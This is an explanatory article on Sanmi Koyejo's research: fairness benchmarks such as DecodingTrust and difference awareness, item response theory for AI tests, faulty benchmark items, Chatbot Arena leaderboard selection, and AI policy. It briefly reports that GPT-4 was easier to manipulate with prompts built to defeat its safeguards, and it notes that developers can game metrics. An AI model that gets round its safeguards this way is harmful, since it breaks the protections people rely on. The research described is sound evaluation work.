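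*DecodingTrust* (2023) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete, in eight areas, including fairness, robustness, privacy, toxicity and stereotypes. Koyejo was one of many coauthors, along with Bo Li and Dawn Song, with whom he later co-founded Virtue AI. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks but was easier to manipulate with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of research on trustworthy language technology, describes *DecodingTrust* as one of the first broad evaluations of companies' closed models.

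### When should a model treat groups differently?

Most fairness tests for language models reward treating every group alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argued that this confuses two meanings of "discriminate": to treat people with prejudice and to recognize a difference. Koyejo and the legal scholar Daniel E. Ho jointly supervised the work, which won a best-paper award at the 2025 ACL conference.

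Treating groups differently is wrongful when it rests on prejudice, but may be justified by facts, the law or an explicit value. The US military draft, for example, applies only to men. Wang and colleagues also mention Google's Gemini, which produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and Anthropic's Claude, which wrongly said that military fitness requirements are the same for both sexes.

Koyejo and his coauthors reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. More than half also left it unclear whether a model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. For example, a model that completes "The woman worked as" with "a nurse" more often than it does "The man worked as" may be repeating a stereotype or reflecting employment figures.

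Their own suite has eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive, testing facts, and four are normative, testing agreement with a stated value.

| Subject | Kind | What the model must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which country had a larger share of Christians |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group a job overrepresents |
| Law | Descriptive | When US law allows or requires different treatment |
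| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group has a stronger claim of persecution |
| Assumptions | Normative | Which assumption about a person does more harm |
| Phrases | Normative | Which statement about a group does more harm |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Which group should get extra help entering a job |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who should avoid a culturally significant item or activity |

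One legal question asks which item a clothing store that bans headwear could forbid a job applicant to wear. The correct answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

In each benchmark, half the questions call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. Difference awareness is the share of the first half on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only where it should. It is the number of correct answers in the first half divided by that number plus the number of questions in the second half on which the model wrongly distinguished between groups.

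Both scores are necessary. A model that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the right one whenever a difference is warranted, gets a perfect 1.0 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness, because half of its distinctions are wrongful. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o looked almost perfectly fair on two popular older benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new suite.

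Models that scored higher on MMLU, an exam benchmark used here to measure capability, had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. At one point the paper describes more capable models as worse at recognizing differences, but its data show no correlation. The evidence on both points is limited because only ten models were tested.

The researchers then added four standard debiasing prompts to three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most sharply on the normative benchmarks. The asylum benchmark was the exception, perhaps because the prompts made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups. The prompts also led some models to replace correct factual answers with wrong ones. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, after an instruction to be fair, answer that neither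 sex was.

Part of this result follows from the prompts. One prompt stated that it was "NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics", which is false for some of the legal questions, so a model that followed it would have to get those wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence against blanket instructions but weaker evidence about debiasing during training, which the team did not test. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences had the opposite problem, raising difference awareness but lowering contextual awareness.

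### Who decides which differences are warranted?

The answers to the descriptive questions come mainly from statistics and law, but the researchers still made choices, such as counting a group as overrepresented in a job if its share of that job exceeded its share of the whole workforce by more than 10 percent. The legal answers reflect US law at the end of 2024. Some involve unequal treatment that is lawful but that many people would consider wrong, so a high score on the legal questions shows knowledge of the law rather than good moral judgment.

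The normative benchmarks are more open to dispute. In the one on affirmative action, the "correct" answer favors extra effort to recruit an underrepresented group. Someone who believes that employers should never consider race would reject that answer, and a model that shared this belief would score badly even if it understood the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may hold different values, and advise them to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose and generally not to average the scores.

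For guidance, they cite the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The principle is controversial, and people who accept it may still disagree about which policy helps the least advantaged most. A developer could use something like metric elicitation to ask affected people what they prefer, but the cancer trial suggests that their answers would differ. The benchmark's main contribution here is to make the values explicit so that people can challenge them.

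The legal benchmark's 2,000 questions come from 132 scenarios, each worded about 15 ways, so it covers fewer distinct situations than its size suggests. Half of the eight benchmarks are explicitly about the United States. All eight use multiple choice, which may not predict how a model writes a story or a recommendation letter.

### Equal scores can hide unequal treatment

Developers often check fairness by comparing a model's performance across subgroups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), which Koyejo co-wrote with researchers at Google and elsewhere, explains why equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, even when the data represent the population well.

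Suppose a model is right for 95 percent of easy cases and 70 percent of hard ones in both patient groups, A and B. If 20 percent of A's cases and 60 percent of B's are hard, its overall accuracy is 90 percent for A and 80 percent for B, even though it is equally accurate for comparable patients. For B to reach 90 percent, the model would have to be more accurate for B's patients than for comparable patients in A.

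The paper recommends stating what might have caused the gap and adjusting for relevant differences, for instance by reweighting the cases. If B had A's mix of easy and hard cases, its accuracy would also be 90 percent. But this adjustment shows only whether the model treats similar patients alike. If B's cases are harder because its patients received worse care earlier, reweighting hides a disparity that a hospital may want to fix. The problem is worse when the data leave out certain patients, because subgroup comparisons and statistical tests like those Schrouff and colleagues used may then both be invalid, unless researchers can justify an assumption about how the patients came to be missing.

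### From test answers to observed behavior

A newer paper from Koyejo's lab casts doubt on question-and-answer fairness tests, including the lab's own. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models questions from the difference-awareness suite and from BBQ, an older bias benchmark. They changed only how the answer choices appeared and whether the model had to answer before or after explaining itself. They ran each of the 22 resulting formats five times.

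On the difference-awareness measure, the format explained at least 90 percent of the variation in scores for half of the combinations of model and subject. The calculation compares the effect of format only with random variation between repeated runs, so even a small effect can account for most of the variation if a model answers consistently.

Some of the reported swings are also smaller than they look. On BBQ questions about physical appearance, the bias score of one model, GLM 4.7 Flash, ranged from 0.122 to −0.002. The paper presents this as a 57-fold difference with a change of direction, but on a scale from −1 to 1 it is a change from mild bias to almost none. The rankings are stronger evidence. In the categories the researchers plotted, models often moved between the top and bottom of the table when only the format changed, so the format alone could change which model a buyer picks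 as the "fairest".

As an alternative, Tang and colleagues had two copies of the same model discuss a question. They told one copy that it was, for example, a Black physician, and gave the other no identity. When the two disagreed, the researchers recorded how often each switched to the other's answer in the next round. They generated 8 million conversations using eight openly available models and questions from three benchmarks.

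In 10 of 48 combinations of model and identity, a copy of the model with an assigned identity held its position more firmly than a copy without one, and the effect was statistically significant on all three benchmarks. Most of these cases involved the identities "Black" or "Older". Knowing the other copy's identity had less consistent effects. GLM 4.7 Flash was more easily persuaded by a copy described as Black than by one described as white, but no other model showed a consistent racial difference of this kind.

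Agreement across three benchmarks makes a chance result less likely. But the conversations all used one prompt format, so they don't show that the new measure avoids the weakness of the old one. The researchers argue that the format's effect cancels out because they compare conversations that share it. That holds only if the format shifts both sides of the comparison equally, and it may instead change how strongly a model reacts to identity. What the results mean for real users is also unclear, since both speakers were AI models and stubbornness in a debate is not obviously a harm.

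## How Koyejo thinks AI should be measured and held accountable

In his recent work, Koyejo treats a test score as evidence for a claim. Anyone who relies on the score should examine the claim, the test and the link between them. A fairness ranking that changes with the answer format does not adequately support a claim about a model's fairness, because it reflects the format as much as the model.

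Koyejo has argued this almost entirely in joint work. His remark to TIME about answers with an error bar is one of the few statements he has made alone. The closest thing to another is a textbook he is writing with Sang Truong, the Stanford researcher who led much of the technical work.

### What a score can support

The plainest statement of Koyejo's position is *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief on which he is the last of four authors. It tells policymakers to ask what exactly a developer is claiming, what the developer tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

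Some claims are about things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic. Others are about constructs, which are properties such as intelligence or reasoning that a tester must infer from answers. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score, so the same benchmark can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

The brief's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65 percent. Some developers have presented high scores as a sign of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues consider five kinds of validity:

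| Kind of validity | Question | What a claim of general reasoning would need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Items that call for many types of reasoning |
| Criterion | Does it agree with an accepted standard? | Comparison with established reasoning tests |
| Construct | Does it measure the intended property? | Evidence that GPQA and general reasoning draw on the same ability |
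| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Success outside science, for example on logic puzzles |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Guidance against reading a high score as true expertise |

They conclude that GPQA mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialized science in general needs more evidence, since the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. The claim about general reasoning is largely unsupported, though a model could still reason very well.

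The brief labels its ratings subjective and gives no rule for how much evidence is enough, so two careful readers could fill in the table differently.

In their textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo set a stricter standard, under which the construct must exist and must cause the answers. They add that data alone cannot establish this, because different underlying structures can produce the same pattern of answers, so a tester needs several kinds of evidence. By this standard, a developer who reports a "reasoning" score should give some reason to think that the model has a single reasoning ability and that this ability causes the results.

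### Separating ability from difficulty

An average score mixes a model's ability with the difficulty of the items it happened to receive. Item response theory separates the two. The simplest version, the Rasch model, puts both on one scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with an ability of 1 will answer 73 percent of items correctly if their difficulty is 0, and 27 percent if it is 2. The formula recovers the same ability from both scores, although the averages alone make it look like two very different models.

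The formula also shows which items are most useful to ask. An item's information about ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The information is 0.25 when difficulty matches ability (*p* = 0.5), but only 0.045 when the item is three units too easy (*p* = 0.95). One matched item therefore gives more information than five of the easy ones, which almost any competent model would get right.

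Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, used this to shorten AI tests, as examiners have long done with adaptive exams such as the GRE:

1. Estimate each item's difficulty from the answers of many earlier models.
2. Give the new model an item and update the estimate of its ability.
3. Choose the unused item with the most information at that estimate.
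4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

The published study covers 22 benchmarks and 183 models. To reach the target precision, adaptive selection needed 50 percent fewer items on average than random selection, and 82 percent fewer at best. In a March 2025 preprint covering 172 models, the reductions were 53 and 86 percent. These figures come from simulated test-takers. Truong and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, where adaptive selection gave a more accurate estimate than random selection over the first 200 items of a benchmark on toxic comments. Stanford's HELM evaluation software now includes the method.

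A later paper, *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), reports larger savings from the same work. It says the method came within 2 percent of full-benchmark accuracy using 1 to 18 percent of the items. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, it reports 95 percent reliability with 31 of 4,985 items, a saving of 99.4 percent. Both figures compare the method with running the whole benchmark. Random sampling would also save a good deal by that standard, so the 50 percent figure is a better measure of what adaptive selection adds.

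The 31 items are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Each item gives at most 0.25 units of information, so 31 items give at most 7.75. That leaves an error variance of at least 0.13, while the simulated abilities had a variance of about 1. Reliability, the share of variation in the estimates that reflects real differences, should then be no more than about 0.89. Reaching 0.95 should take at least 76 items, which would still be a tiny part of the benchmark.

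The design of another comparison in the study favors the new method. The researchers used a model's results on 50 items to predict which of 50 others it would answer correctly. Truong and colleagues report that the Rasch model scored 0.78 and the average score 0.5, which is chance. But an average assigns the same probability to every new item, so it could only be expected to score 0.5. The result shows that knowing item difficulty helps with prediction, but not that average scores are useless for ranking models that took the same test. On one shared benchmark, the Rasch estimates and the averages produced identical rankings.

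Estimating difficulty is expensive because many models must answer every item, so the team trained one program to predict difficulty from an item's text and another to write new items of a chosen difficulty. People still have to check the generated items, because an item can have the intended difficulty and test nothing useful. For example, one generated passage explains that people love going to the beach, then asks, "Where do people go to the beach?"

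### Faulty items

Better statistics cannot fix a test whose answer key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025) had several leading models answer items from 15 older benchmarks, then inspected every item that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 items from GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected one answer. Those 27 items are 9 percent of the sample, although their text gives the error rate as 5 percent.

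Koyejo's group looked for a way to find such items without reading all of them. On a sound item, models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better than weaker ones. If the weaker models do better, the item may be faulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, measured how strongly each item's results correlated with results on the other items and sent the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks to human reviewers. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84 percent of the flagged items were faulty. For GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faults beyond the 88 that Vendrow's team had already marked among 997 items.

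One faulty AIR-Bench item used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had apparently turned a seven into a three, which removed the correct answer from the options. Several medical items referred to images that the benchmark did not include.

About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K items, as HELM graded them, were faulty, and roughly 28 of those faults came from the grading software rather than the questions. The software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In an average score, such errors would look like weak arithmetic.

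According to the introduction to *Fantastic Bugs*, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after revision. The roadmap illustrates the same jump with a chart in which the model's accuracy rises from 80.9 to 94.6 percent after 8.8 percent of the items are removed. Removal alone cannot account for that increase, because even if the model had failed every removed item, its score would have risen only to 88.7 percent. Regrading correct answers that the software had rejected might explain the rest, but the chart shows removal as the only cause. Until the full calculation is published, the example is not a reliable measure of how much faulty items distort rankings.

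### Do tests designed for people suit AI?

Item response theory was developed around exams taken by thousands of varied people. AI benchmarks often have results from fewer than 100 models, many of which share designs and training data. Truong and colleagues found that their fault detector worked better with more models from more developers. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, but few new benchmarks will have that many.

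A deeper problem is that the detector relies on the assumption that one ability explains all the answers. If a math test includes a few items that depend on a separate skill, the detector may wrongly flag them as faulty. In the adaptive-testing study, estimating a separate ability for each model on each benchmark predicted its answers somewhat better than estimating a single ability (0.87 against 0.83, where 0.5 is chance). The roadmap cites a study of 591 language models in which one general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation across benchmarks, leaving about a third unexplained.

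The roadmap also warns that an item may be easier for one family of models than for another of equal ability. Leaked test items are an obvious possible cause. If one developer's training data contained the answers, its models would look more able, and the formula could not show why.

Koyejo's coauthors have a good reply to part of this objection. Truong and colleagues prove that if a total score captures everything a test reveals about ability, and answers are otherwise independent, then the Rasch model must hold. Leaderboards that rank models by a single average therefore already rely on this assumption without testing it. Item response theory at least makes it testable.

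Estimating a model's ability doesn't establish what that ability is. In the adaptive-testing study, Truong and colleagues suggest that ability might reflect how closely a model matches the internet text it was trained on, and that a question is hard when the model has seen little like it. They had not tested this. If they are right, a very precise estimate could still be a poor guide to reasoning.

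The roadmap leaves safety evaluation and red-teaming out of its scope because the right response depends on context and values. Yet two of its main illustrations come from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. One tracks the safety of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 across four versions, with estimated abilities of −0.63 in January 2023, 0.79 in March, 0.99 in June and 0.02 in November. The roadmap presents this as an improvement followed by a decline that a single test would have missed.

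The January date is wrong. OpenAI released that version in January 2024, so it belongs at the end of the series. In the right order, the score rises slightly from March to June 2023 and then falls twice, which strengthens the case for repeated testing. But the benchmark had faults, and the series alone cannot show whether the model became more dangerous or only less likely to refuse.

The textbook goes further than the roadmap here. One chapter treats red-teaming as measurement and covers when the success rates of two sets of attacks can validly be compared. The book comes from AI Measurement Science (AIMS), a Stanford community that also runs a course and publishes software. The AIMS Measurement Data Bank collects results for individual test items, along with the test conditions and how each answer was scored. It lists about 1.18 million items on reasoning and 444,000 on safety, with some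 counted under more than one subject. An outsider could use records like these to find the "$7.00" error, which would not show up in a published average.

### Who controls the leaderboard?

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), including Koyejo, argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a sound test can still mislead if some companies can choose which results to publish. They studied Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta, for example, tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

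Chance alone makes this an advantage. If 27 equally good versions each received a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available parameters shared about 30 percent. In their experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related automated test.

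The Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any developer could submit more versions for testing. They also argued that private versions may differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer partly means choosing the better model. The second point is a fair criticism of the simple calculation above, but it doesn't justify hiding the number of attempts, which readers need to judge how much of a lead is luck. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

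Koyejo also co-wrote *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which argues that evaluation needs its own institutions and shared norms, as safety testing has in older industries. The textbook describes incentive problems for both developers, who can game a metric, and evaluators, who can tailor their work to please their audience.

### What governments should require

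In their brief, Salaudeen and colleagues ask for a rule requiring companies to state, before deploying AI in a critical area such as healthcare, which claims their tests are meant to support and why the tests are valid evidence for those claims. The brief does not specify which agency would check the answers or what would happen if they were poor.

It supports the request by noting that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already uses benchmarks to classify risk. This is true but incomplete. Under that article, a model is also presumed to be high-impact if its training used more than a set amount of computation, so a bad benchmark would not decide every case.

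"Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", a 2025 article in *Science* by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, including Koyejo, recommends that governments encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who look for faults in good faith.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had warned earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that a high standard of evidence can delay rules that are already needed. Companies hold much of the relevant information and can call for more research to postpone regulation, as the tobacco industry did. Casper and his colleagues want early rules to focus on producing evidence, through measures such as reporting and access for outsiders.

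The two papers recommend many of the same first steps but differ more on the danger of waiting, where Koyejo's position depends on who has to prove what. A high standard of validity protects the public if a company must show that its safety tests are valid before it deploys a system, but protects the company if a regulator must produce a valid measurement of a risk before it can act. No such measurement exists for many of the newest risks. The brief puts the burden on developers for deployment in critical areas, but says little about what a regulator should do when neither side has good evidence.

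### Languages that AI serves badly

Koyejo's concern with measurement includes people whom AI tests barely cover. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (Pava, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford white paper he co-wrote, reports that most major language models work worse in languages with little digital text and often miss the cultural context. It calls for investment in research that involves speakers of these languages and lets them keep a fair share of control over the data.

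More data will not be enough if the tests are poor. A native speaker reviewed the Thai exam for Truong and colleagues. Many of the faults were cultural assumptions or ambiguities that a non-native speaker would probably have missed, even with translation tools. Some questions required a judgment based on Thai social norms and had no single correct answer. A developer who used the exam unrevised could have trained a model toward the wrong answers and reported the result as progress in Thai.
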